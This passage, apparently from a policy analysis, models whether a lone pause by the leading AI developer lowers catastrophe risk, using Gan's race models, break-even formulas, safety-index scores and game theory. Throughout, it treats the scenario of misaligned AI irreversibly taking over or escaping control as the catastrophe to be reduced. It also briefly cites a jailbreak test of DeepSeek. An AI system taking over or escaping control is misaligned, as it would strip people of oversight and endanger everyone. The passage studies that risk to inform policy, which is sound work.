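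The measurements are roughly consistent with a lead of four to eight months, but they don't reveal the catch-up time, because the leader was advancing the whole time. That also requires the diffusion share, which nobody has measured. Gan's formula, with the follower's own research at a constant speed, gives these catch-up times in months:

| Lead | No diffusion | 50% diffusion | 80% diffusion | 90% diffusion |
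|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 8 months | 8 | 11 | 16 | 20 |

The AI Futures Project's answer to this uncertainty is that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But that would be hard to detect in time. If the leader halts with a 6-point gap and checks after three months, a follower that copies nothing will be 3 points behind and will catch up in another three months. A follower that relied on diffusion for 80 percent of its progress will be about 3.5 points behind and will need another nine months. To tell them apart, the leader would have to measure a half-point difference, but Epoch's estimate of the gap in 2026 is 8 points, with a margin of error from 7 to 11.

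## Does a pause by the leader alone lower the total risk?

In Gan's two-country model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research, lowers the total risk from 80 to 29 percent. But the size of the reduction depends heavily on Gan's assumptions about safety research, and most of the benefit disappears if the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader has finished.

### How waiting buys safety

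Gan writes the hazard from one country's AI as

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast the country's capability is rising. Both h and k grow with capability. S is the country's stock of safety knowledge, and it shrinks both hazards in the same proportion: every 0.7 added to S cuts them in half. Knowledge keeps its full value in the basic version, so whatever researchers learn from a weak model also protects against much stronger ones.

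At full speed, the leader's hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1, and a month at the final rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, because better models speed up research. The leader is halfway up the capability scale after 15 months and crosses the upper half in the last three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in that upper half.

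Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much a one-month pause reduces risk for a single developer. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over all remaining months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Over the whole climb from 0 to 1, which Gan calls the takeoff, H is 1.39, which gives a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A month of safety research at the usual pace removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so a one-month pause at the start lowers H by about 0.12. The month itself adds only about 0.002, because the current model is weak and nobody is building a stronger one. If the developer moves its research compute into safety, the reduction is about 0.26.

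A month-long pause becomes less valuable as the takeoff goes on. Pausing starts to raise the risk between months 15 and 17, depending on what the developer does with its idle chips. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and little capability growth remains for new knowledge to make safer.

The developer also loses part of the gain after it restarts. Compute quadruples during a year's pause, which doubles research speed at any given capability. The developer then climbs the scale in about 11 months instead of 18, so it finishes only about five months late and has less time for safety research on the way up. By Gan's equations, the danger at each capability is about a tenth of its full-speed value just after the pause, but about a fifth at the top of the scale.

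Gan assumes that advancing AI capabilities quickly creates no more step hazard in total than advancing them slowly. He notes that if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, faster development after a pause could add risk.

### Where the inputs come from

Gan's main inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In it, imagined outside assessors estimate a 75 percent chance that a full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months would end with AI irreversibly taking over. They also estimate that a government cap on each company's risk could reduce this to about 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast the takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

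Gan also needs to know how much danger a month of safety research removes. Nobody has measured this, so he infers it from the 40 percent. He treats the regime in the example as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute fixed and safety research continuing at its usual pace, and solves for the productivity that would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. This gives the 8.3 percent a month. After a year at that rate, 36 percent of the later hazard remains, so the cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The hazard during the pause adds 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

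The calibration therefore guarantees that a one-year pause greatly reduces the leader's own risk, so the 29 percent is not evidence that pausing works. The model can still show how much of the assumed benefit remains when a follower keeps racing, and how a pause compares with other ways of slowing down.

In the single-developer paper, Gan varies the productivity of safety research while keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent. At the fitted productivity, a 12-month pause with safety research lowers the developer's risk to 20 percent. The same pause lowers it to 40 percent if the research is half as productive, and to 54 percent if it is a quarter as productive.

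Even if safety research achieves nothing, an early pause lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because capabilities climb faster afterwards, leaving fewer months with dangerous models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The early benefit depends entirely on the assumption that the faster climb adds no danger of its own.

The 75 percent is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the leader's own full-speed risk were 25 percent, he finds that a race between the two countries would carry a 28 percent risk. Cumulative hazard in his model is proportional to h and k, so the same 12-month pause would leave a risk of about 7 percent. The pause would still remove about three quarters of the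 risk, but that would be 21 percentage points instead of 51.

### Adding a follower that keeps racing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a deadline instead of a rival. The developer may not reach any capability more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan shows that, among pauses followed by the same climb in capability as before, cumulative hazard is lowest with either no pause or the longest one the deadline allows. So if a pause helps at all, only the deadline limits how long the developer should pause in this model.

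The two-country paper replaces the deadline with a follower country. The table compares the two papers using the same settings for the leader. The last column shows the results without the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

| What the leader does | Risk with no rival | Total risk, follower racing | Part from the follower's systems | Total if the follower stays dangerous |
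|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 75% | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses 12 months, compute to safety research | 20% | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| Races, but moves customers' compute into safety research | 46% | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Pauses 12 months, compute to customers | 63% | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Uses only older models for research | 68% | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 47% | 99% |

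(The pause with safety research starts at month 1.5 in the single-developer paper and at month 0 in the two-country one.)

A racing follower adds 5 points to the risk if the leader races too, and 9 points if the leader pauses for safety research. The added risk is small because the follower catches up at 0, the bottom of the capability scale, where the leader stops. The follower starts slightly below 0 and needs the whole 12 months to get there. Gan assumes that a country's systems pose no catastrophe hazard until they reach 0, so the follower's racing is harmless throughout the leader's pause. When the leader restarts, it does research about eight times as fast as the follower could by itself at the same capability, so it pulls away before the follower's models become very dangerous.

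The same assumption explains why a 12-month mutual pause does hardly any better, leaving the risk at 27 percent. Stopping the follower for a year removes almost no danger that year. Only longer mutual pauses lower the risk much further, to 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause and 1.5 percent with a 48-month pause.

A leader can also pause for longer by slowing the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, would let the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12, with a total risk of 18 percent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would allow a pause of 13.5 months, with a total risk of 24 percent. Gan does not model what either measure would cost or whether it is feasible.

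If the leader uses its idle compute to serve customers, a lone pause accomplishes much less, and the follower overtakes the leader before the pause ends. This pause resembles the simplest measure on the AI Futures Project's list, a temporary rule that companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The project prefers this rule as a first step because it is easy to enforce, and sees it as a stopgap until something better is ready.

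In the third row of the table, the leader keeps racing without slowing down but takes compute from customers to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. This cuts the total risk from 80 to 57 percent without reducing its lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies this option for a single developer. If customers give up about 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the developer uses more of the safety compute early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. A pause is roughly twice as effective as the approach in the third row, but part of its benefit comes from the extra safety compute rather than from stopping.

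### Why slowing down late backfires

Two policies in the table lower the leader's risk when it has no rival but raise the total risk when a follower is racing. Both slow the leader near the top of the scale.

A monthly risk ceiling limits how much risk developers may take each month. The AI Futures Project thinks the best regime in principle is a version in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and it gives 1 percent a month per company as an example. Gan's ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He chose that level so that obeying it would use up exactly one year of lead.

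The leader races at full speed until month 13, when it reaches the ceiling about a third of the way up the scale. It then advances only as fast as the ceiling allows and puts the spare compute into safety. With no rival, this lowers the risk only from 75 to 65 percent, because the leader has a cumulative hazard of about 0.20 when it reaches the ceiling, and 17 more months at 4.9 percent a month add about 0.84.

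If the follower keeps racing, the total risk rises to 97 percent. The follower can copy from a leader that is far up the scale and moving slowly, so the lead shrinks to 1.5 months at its lowest. The follower also has no ceiling on its hazard and learns about safety more slowly. By Gan's formulas, a follower that reached the top of the scale at month 30 would have a hazard of nearly 80 percent a month from its existing models alone, about 16 times the leader's ceiling. The follower's systems account for 47 points of the total risk, compared with 13 in a full-speed race.

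The other policy lets developers use only older models to do AI research. The AI Futures Project suggested models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Gan sets the delay at 21 months so that it also uses up a year of lead. An old model is nearly as good as a new one while progress is slow, but it falls far behind once progress speeds up, so the rule slows the leader most at the end. The total risk under this rule is 87 percent, of which 36 points come from the follower's systems.

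Slowing down evenly works better, up to a point. Suppose the leader holds capability research to a fixed share of its compute and keeps safety research at 5 percent. With no rival, the best capability share in Gan's calculation is 0.06 percent, and the risk is 6 percent. But if a follower is racing, a leader that slow would lose its lead after about 14 months. The smallest share that keeps the lead throughout is 0.85 percent, which leaves a total risk of 72 percent, most of it from the follower's systems. The safest share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, with a total risk of 57 percent. If the leader also raises its safety share to 25 percent, a capability share of 5 percent brings the total risk down to 41 percent. With a follower racing, a 12-month pause at the start leaves a lower total risk than any of these options.

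### The case for slowing down late

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI systems could help with safety research. It expects that limiting research to a fixed share of compute would mostly add time at low capability, which it considers a weakness.

Gan's single-developer paper tests part of this argument. He lets safety research become three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, lets half of all safety knowledge become useless along the way, and then looks for the best time to start a 12-month pause:

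| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9 | 30% | 27% |

(The developer in this test climbs at its original pace after the pause instead of sprinting, which is why the first row shows 15 percent and not 20.)

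Waiting helps only if both changes happen together, and then only by 3 points. That result compares pauses with each other, and the results for the ceiling are more favorable to the AI Futures Project. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the ceiling lowers a lone developer's risk by 65 points, compared with 55 for a 12-month safety pause. If safety research benefits from total compute, and not just from its share, the ceiling lowers the risk by 74 points and the safety pause by 68. In less favorable versions, the ceiling can raise the risk by as much as 24 points, while the safety pause always lowers it by at least 21.

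It is less clear whether those favorable cases would hold with a racing follower, because Gan's results with a follower assume constant productivity. Better safety research would make the leader's systems safer, but not the follower's unless the follower used it too.

The 97 percent figure is also an unfair test of the AI Futures Project's proposal, because Gan's ceiling never changes, whereas the project would relax its limit if China sped up. The project also acknowledges that time at low capability may be more valuable when rivals can easily steal or copy from American models, as the follower does in Gan's model.

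In the single-developer paper, Gan also examines a safer way to obey the ceiling. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, then repeats the original climb. Because compute has quadrupled, the climb needs only an eighth of it, and the rest continues to go to safety. The plan meets both the ceiling and the deadline and leaves a 2 percent risk. Customers get nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received.

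The plan works as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times Gan's fitted value. Below 0.57 times that value, no plan can keep both promises, because even a developer that did only safety research could not learn enough in 30 months. The leader would also finish at month 30, about seven months later than after an ordinary pause, which would give a racing follower more time to advance.

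### If the follower stays dangerous

Under independent closure, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The leader's extra safety knowledge protects its own systems, but the follower still has to get through the most dangerous part of the scale with much less knowledge.

A mutual pause alone doesn't solve this. If both countries stop for 24 months, the risk is 7 percent under first-arrival closure but 79 percent if the follower stays dangerous, because the follower resumes development after the pause and its safety research is slower.

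What helps is a safer follower. Gan tries two versions:

| The follower's safety knowledge | Both race | Leader pauses 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at half the leader's full-speed rate | 99% | 94% |
| Grows at the leader's full-speed rate | 94% | 62% |
| Grows at half that rate, plus half of the leader's own progress | 94% | 47% |

The last row suggests that publishing safety research could be worth more than any further pausing. If the leader's safety lessons reach the follower, the pause protects people from both countries' systems. In the extension of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, shared lessons gave the follower an incentive to cut corners. Gan's model rules this out because the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does.

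The drop from 99 to 94 percent is larger than it looks. A 99 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of about 4.6 and a 94 percent risk is about 2.8, so the pause removes nearly 40 percent of the hazard, but enough remains that a catastrophe is still very likely. In the milder 25 percent scenario, the same scaling as before gives a risk of about 60 percent in a race and about 45 percent after the pause. This reduction is much smaller than under first-arrival closure, where the risk falls from 28 to 7 percent.

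Which closure rule is more realistic depends on what the winner could do with its AI. The winner could use it to defend against rivals. Gan suggests in the single-developer paper that an AI at the top of the scale, if still under control, could also help make its successors safe. That would cover the winner's own later models, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a rival that was still climbing the scale unless the winner could make the rival stop or persuade it to use the same safety methods. Treating the two closure rules as equally likely gives a risk of about 90 percent in a race and about 62 percent after the leader's pause.

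### If the takeoff is slower

Gan also reruns the model with what he calls a slow takeoff, which lasts 36 months at full speed. That length is not extreme in the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, where median estimates for this period range from 9 to 18 months and estimates for the slowest tenth of cases start at 3.6 years.

With the slower takeoff, a race carries an 87 percent risk. The best pause by the leader alone lowers that to 49 percent, compared with 29 percent under the faster takeoff. This pause starts at about month 15 instead of immediately, and it can still last only about 12 months before the follower overtakes the leader.

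Growth in compute probably explains the later start. In an 18-month takeoff, a year's pause at the start delays the finish by about five months. In a 36-month takeoff, the same pause delays it by only about two, because the leader has longer to make up the lost ground. That leaves little extra time for safety research during the takeoff. If the leader waits until month 15 to pause, the finish is delayed by more than four months, and models are still weak enough then that waiting adds little risk.

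Longer mutual pauses are also less effective. A 36-month pause by both countries leaves a 10 percent risk instead of 2 percent, and almost all of that risk comes from the follower's systems.

### How much rests on one author

All these probabilities come from three working papers that Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, released in November 2026. The papers share one model and one set of inputs, so their agreement adds no support. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. The AI Futures Project also believes that a US slowdown could substantially reduce the risk, but this doesn't independently confirm Gan's result, because he took his estimate of what safety research achieves from the project's example.

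Gan credits Damon Binder and Nick Bostrom with the rule that waiting a month is worthwhile when the danger it prevents later exceeds the danger of standing still. He also notes that in one of Bostrom's models a later pause can be worth more than an early one, and that Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can lower total risk when standing still is dangerous. These ideas support the structure of Gan's calculation, but they do not verify the 29 percent figure.

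Race models with a different structure can give less encouraging answers. The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out safety knowledge, so if a pause uses up lead that the leader needs, it can only raise the risk. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a pause by the leader alone keeps the danger down only until the rival catches up. After that, how dangerous the race becomes depends on the rival's choices.

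## What if the lead passes to a less careful developer?

If a developer pauses for longer than its competitors need to catch up, it loses the lead, possibly to a less careful developer. Opponents of a lone pause often conclude that a careful developer should keep going, because stopping would only let a worse one finish first. *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?* (Remmelt, 2026) breaks this argument into premises. One is that careless developers will keep scaling up their AI whatever anyone else does. Another is that a careful developer that falls behind can no longer make the most advanced AI safer, while one that stays ahead can build and distribute a safer version. Remmelt also includes a premise that counts against continuing, which is that careless developers learn from the careful one, so its progress speeds them up too.

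### The break-even point

Suppose a leader is sure to finish first if it keeps going, and its AI then has a probability p_L of causing a catastrophe. A pause would lower this to p_L', because researchers learn something in the meantime. But it would also create a probability q that a rival with a risk of p_R finishes first instead. The total risk with the pause is

(1 − q) × p_L' + q × p_R

The pause lowers the risk if this comes to less than p_L, which means that

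q < (p_L − p_L')/(p_R − p_L')

The top of the fraction is how much the pause helps if the leader still wins. The bottom is how much worse a win by the rival would be than a win by the leader after pausing.

For example, suppose the pause lowers the leader's risk from 40 to 30 percent. If the rival's risk is 60 percent, the pause helps only if the chance that it lets the rival win is below one third (10/30). If the rival's risk is 42 percent, the pause helps as long as that chance is below 83 percent (10/12). If the rival's risk is below 40 percent, the pause helps even if the rival is certain to win.

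The table gives the break-even value of q for other cases in which the leader's risk without a pause is 40 percent:

| Leader's risk after the pause | Rival's risk 42% | Rival's risk 50% | Rival's risk 60% | Rival's risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 50% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 30% | 83% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% | 91% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

The argument against pausing is strong in the top right of the table, where the pause teaches researchers little and the rival is reckless, and weak in the bottom left.

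Gan's follower is more reckless than any rival in the table. In his calibration, its systems alone would carry a risk of roughly 95 percent, while a 12-month safety pause lowers the risk from the leader's systems alone from 75 to 20 percent. The break-even value is therefore a little over 70 percent, but it is that high because Gan assumes that a year of safety research lowers the risk so much.

The value of q depends on the length of the pause and on how fast the follower moves. In the earlier table of catch-up times, a six-month pause would lose the lead in two of the 12 combinations of lead and diffusion, and a 12-month pause would lose it in eight. These counts are not probabilities, since the combinations aren't equally likely. A leader that loses the lead may still finish first, as in Gan's three-year pause.

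Two changes to the assumptions make a pause look better. First, the rival might have some chance of winning even without a pause. If that chance is 20 percent, the total risk without a pause in the first example rises from 40 to 44 percent, and pausing helps as long as the rival's chance of winning after the pause is below 47 percent. Second, the rival's AI might be dangerous even if the rival finishes second. If both sides eventually build their AI and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 76 percent without the pause and 72 percent with it, so the pause helps slightly no matter who finishes first.

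### How much more dangerous are the rivals?

Published comparisons of AI companies cover their safety practices, which are only a rough guide to p_L and p_R. In the broadest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies from 0 to 4. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives xAI, an American company, 0.65 and China's DeepSeek 0.47. Both received failing grades, as did the French company Mistral.

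Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, ranked above the American company xAI, so these results poorly fit a contrast between careful American developers and careless Chinese ones. The gaps at the top are also small. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI took its place, the leader's score for its practices would change by 0.38 points on a four-point scale, so the first column of the table above might be the relevant one.

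The low scores may partly reflect unanswered surveys. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and that Mistral thinks the framework doesn't suit its open models. All nine companies failed at preparing for existential threats, the category closest to what p_L and p_R measure, so even the most careful developer on the list may have a high p_L.

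Evidence about Chinese companies alone points to a difference in openness. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine models had published results by the time of launch. The companies may have run tests in private, though, and the figures cover only China, so they can't measure a gap with another country.

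Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on AI competition with China, compares the safeguards of American and Chinese models. It cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also notes that Chinese labs often release the weights of models with dangerous uses, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Anthropic competes with these labs, though the test figures come from CAISI.

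These findings are about misuse, and a model that refuses criminals more reliably is not necessarily one that its developer can control. They make it likely that some rivals are less careful than the leading American companies, but we can't tell from them whether p_R is 42 or 60 percent when p_L is 40. The break-even value in the example is 83 percent in the first case and one third in the second, so the claim that a careful developer must not stop goes well beyond the evidence.

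The leader can also try to lower p_R. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the US might want to share some of its research on controlling AI even if China shares nothing, because Chinese models might then be less likely to escape control. If sharing lowered the rival's risk from 60 to 50 percent, the break-even value in the example would rise from one third to one half.

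### How careless developers can spread

How careful a developer is can change. In the six months before the index came out, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

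*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how carelessness could spread among developers that copy whoever does best. It uses evolutionary game theory, which tracks how common each type of behavior becomes in a population over time. Developers race in pairs over many rounds. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step per round. An unsafe one skips the precautions and advances s steps, where s is more than 1. Developers earn a small income each round, and the first to finish also wins a large prize. With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains.

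If the race is short, the prize matters much more than the income along the way. Payoffs are averages per round, so a developer that finishes s times sooner gets s times as much out of the prize. Taking the prize as 1:

- Two safe developers share it and get 1/2 each.
- A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, and the unsafe one gets (1 − p) × s on average.
- Two unsafe developers get (1 − p) × s/2 each.

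Everyone does better in an all-safe population than in an all-unsafe one if 1/2 > (1 − p) × s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s. But developers copy their more successful rivals, and the type that earns more in an evenly mixed population tends to take over. Safe developers earn more in that mix only if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p) × s + (1 − p) × s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Suppose unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, as in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Safety is then better for the population once the risk of disaster passes 33 percent, but it tends to spread only once the risk passes 78 percent. Between those levels, developers copy one another's unsafe choices and all end up worse off. Han and colleagues calculate that every developer is unsafe 81 percent of the time when the risk is 75 percent, and almost never when it is 90 percent.

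The faster developer takes the whole prize, so even a tiny speed advantage is enough to win it. Even as the speed ratio s approaches 1, safety spreads only if the risk exceeds two thirds. More competitors raise this threshold. When s is 1.5, it rises from 78 to 94 percent with five competitors in each race.

The model also includes a conditionally safe developer, which starts out safe and then copies its opponent's previous move. In a short race it does no better than a developer that is always safe, since one careful round is enough to lose the prize. In a very long race, the income earned each round matters more than the prize, and conditional safety helps keep the unsafe type from becoming common even if outsiders rarely catch unsafe work. Han and colleagues therefore warn that announcements of imminent powerful AI could make developers less careful.

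This gives some support to the fear of handing the field to careless developers, but it is not a reason for a careful developer to race. If a careful developer drops its precautions to keep up, it becomes unsafe too, its p_L rises toward p_R, and it loses the advantage that was supposed to justify staying ahead.

The mechanism also needs time to work, because developers in the model learn by copying the winners of many races, while the race to the first powerful AI might happen only once. The model includes only developers' earnings, so its result that speed is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent applies only to developers, not to the public.

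### Who holds power after a safe win

Some people would oppose a lone pause even if the rival were just as careful, because they care about who controls powerful AI afterwards. Enmity (e) in the model by Armstrong and colleagues expresses this concern. Adding it to the break-even condition gives

q < (p_L − p_L')/(p_R − p_L' + e × (1 − p_R))

The new term is the probability that the rival wins without a catastrophe, multiplied by how bad that would be. With the leader's risk falling from 40 to 30 percent, the break-even values are:

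| Value lost if the rival wins safely (e) | Rival's risk 42% | Rival's risk 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |

A little enmity (e) makes a big difference to the case for a pause when the rival is nearly as careful as the leader. At e = 1, the leader considers a safe win by the rival as bad as a catastrophe, so how careful the rival is no longer matters. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about a pause because they differ in how bad they think a safe win by the rival would be.

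Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles AI relations with China for the Trump administration, seems to be near the bottom of the table. On 8 September 2026 he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He later told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this."

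China's refusal to pause would make an American pause unilateral, but China wouldn't necessarily win as a result. Even at e = 1, the pause in the example is worthwhile if the chance that it makes the rival win is below 14 percent. A short pause by a leader that is far enough ahead could meet that condition. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent also assumed in his remark that China would refuse to cooperate. In November he said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still expects the two countries to compete, though.

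Anthropic gives more detailed reasons to fear a Chinese lead. Authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. A government that controls a new model could also use its military abilities within weeks. The essay's example is Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

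A less careful developer can do harm while it leads, even if no one ever finishes the race. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, a leader that falls behind during a pause can regain the lead, but its rival may do damage in the meantime. The break-even formula leaves out both the possible recovery and the damage.

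Anthropic also argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without proper tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It wants the US and its allies to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models, and thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Although Anthropic's essay is not about pauses, a lead of that size would make a pause of several months much less risky. These policies would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

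### Is the rival certain to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the idea that a country has to race because its opponent will. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept and change them in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

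| Step in the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the opponent races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change rests on dangers that remain even if developers learn to make AI do what they intend, such as war to stop an opponent from getting AGI first, or a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. The second rests on doubts about a "decisive strategic advantage," a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. A country might need to be many steps ahead to get one, and an opponent could prevent that by stealing the leading model or sabotaging data centers. These doubts affect e directly, because a rival's safe win is less frightening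 if it doesn't let the rival dominate everyone else.

In the last row, not racing becomes the best response to an opponent that doesn't race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating but each wants to cooperate only if the other will. This result requires the final change, because after the first two, racing is still never worse than not racing and is better if the opponent races.

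A country that holds back alone gets 0 in every row, less than it gets if both race, so the payoffs favor racing against an opponent that is sure to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which is the one that matters for a unilateral pause. They consider it unrealistic because no country is guaranteed to race, and holding back makes an opponent less likely to race. They add in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than an opponent's dominance, which would count against racing even if the opponent were sure to race.

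Their claim that there was no real race in 2025 has held up less well. They cited low government spending on the most advanced AI, movement of talent between countries, and the many leading models with open weights. By May 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private.

Much safety research consists of testing models for danger, and the results are of little use to a developer that will not stop when its model fails. Any careful developer that decides never to pause while others continue has therefore given up part of what made it careful.

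### Would a lone pause slow the rival too?

The executive director of PauseAI US, an advocacy group, believes that a US-only pause would make the world safer than no pause, although the group mainly seeks an international one. The director argues that other countries would no longer have American research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights themselves.

Some of the strongest support for this comes from people who want the US to stay ahead. Bessent told Congress that Chinese models "distill from the US models," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, and Anthropic also credits distillation for much of China's ability to keep up. If they are right, a pause would remove part of what keeps China close, so q is lower than it would be against a rival that did its own research.

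In the earlier example with 80 percent diffusion, the follower gains 6 points during a 12-month pause, compared with 12 if the leader had kept moving. Once it catches up with the leader, it continues at a fifth of its old speed. A follower that copies nothing doesn't slow down, but it still needs six months to reach the point where the leader stopped, so the most advanced AI in the world is six months behind where it would have been.

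Critics of lone pauses answer that the gap still closes. If the leader then restarts, the two countries are close together just as AI becomes most dangerous, and neither can easily risk slowing down again. The world as a whole could move more slowly, as the PauseAI US director argues, and still be in more danger at the end, as the critics argue. A slower rival may use the extra time to make its systems safer, which lowers p_R, or it may keep racing without improving its precautions.

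## Does a delay spread dangerous capabilities to more actors?

Many companies, governments and research groups have weaker AI than the leader and its closest rival. A pause that gives them time to develop dangerous capabilities could raise the total risk even if the leader uses the time well and keeps its lead.

### Why the number of holders matters

If every actor with a dangerous model has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe with n such actors is 1 − 0.95^n. That is about 10 percent with two actors, 19 percent with four and 34 percent with eight.

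In practice, the holders' risks would not be independent. If they all copied the same model, they might share a flaw that causes a catastrophe either for all of them or for none. If half of each holder's 5 percent risk came from such a flaw, the total risk with eight holders would be about 21 percent instead of 34 percent.

Later holders may also be less careful than the first, and some may want to cause harm. If the first two holders carry a 5 percent risk each and the next six carry 10 percent each, the combined risk is 52 percent. More holders can also make each one more dangerous, since in most race models extra competitors lead teams to take fewer precautions.

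### How capabilities spread while the leader stands still

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of this. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train models that only the largest developers could afford before. The performance effect is that the largest developers can train better models for the same money. In an ordinary race, capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead.

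Pilz and colleagues point out that smaller actors catch up if performance reaches a ceiling, because the leaders then gain little from further improvements in compute efficiency. A pause works like a temporary ceiling for the leader. The leader stops using efficiency improvements to build more capable models, while everyone else can still use them to reach existing capabilities with less compute.

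Actors can also get capabilities without waiting for prices to fall:

| Route | What the actor needs | What changes when the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Copying published methods | Its own training run | The leader finds fewer new methods, but old ones stay public |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Access to that model and a training run | The model stops improving, but customers can still use it |
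| Stealing or downloading a finished model | Enough chips to run it | There is nothing newer to take, and security has time to improve |
| Waiting for cheaper training | A moderate budget | Prices may fall more slowly, but probably don't stop falling |

Leading developers publish much less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. A pause could speed up this spread if researchers left the paused company for one that was still developing AI.

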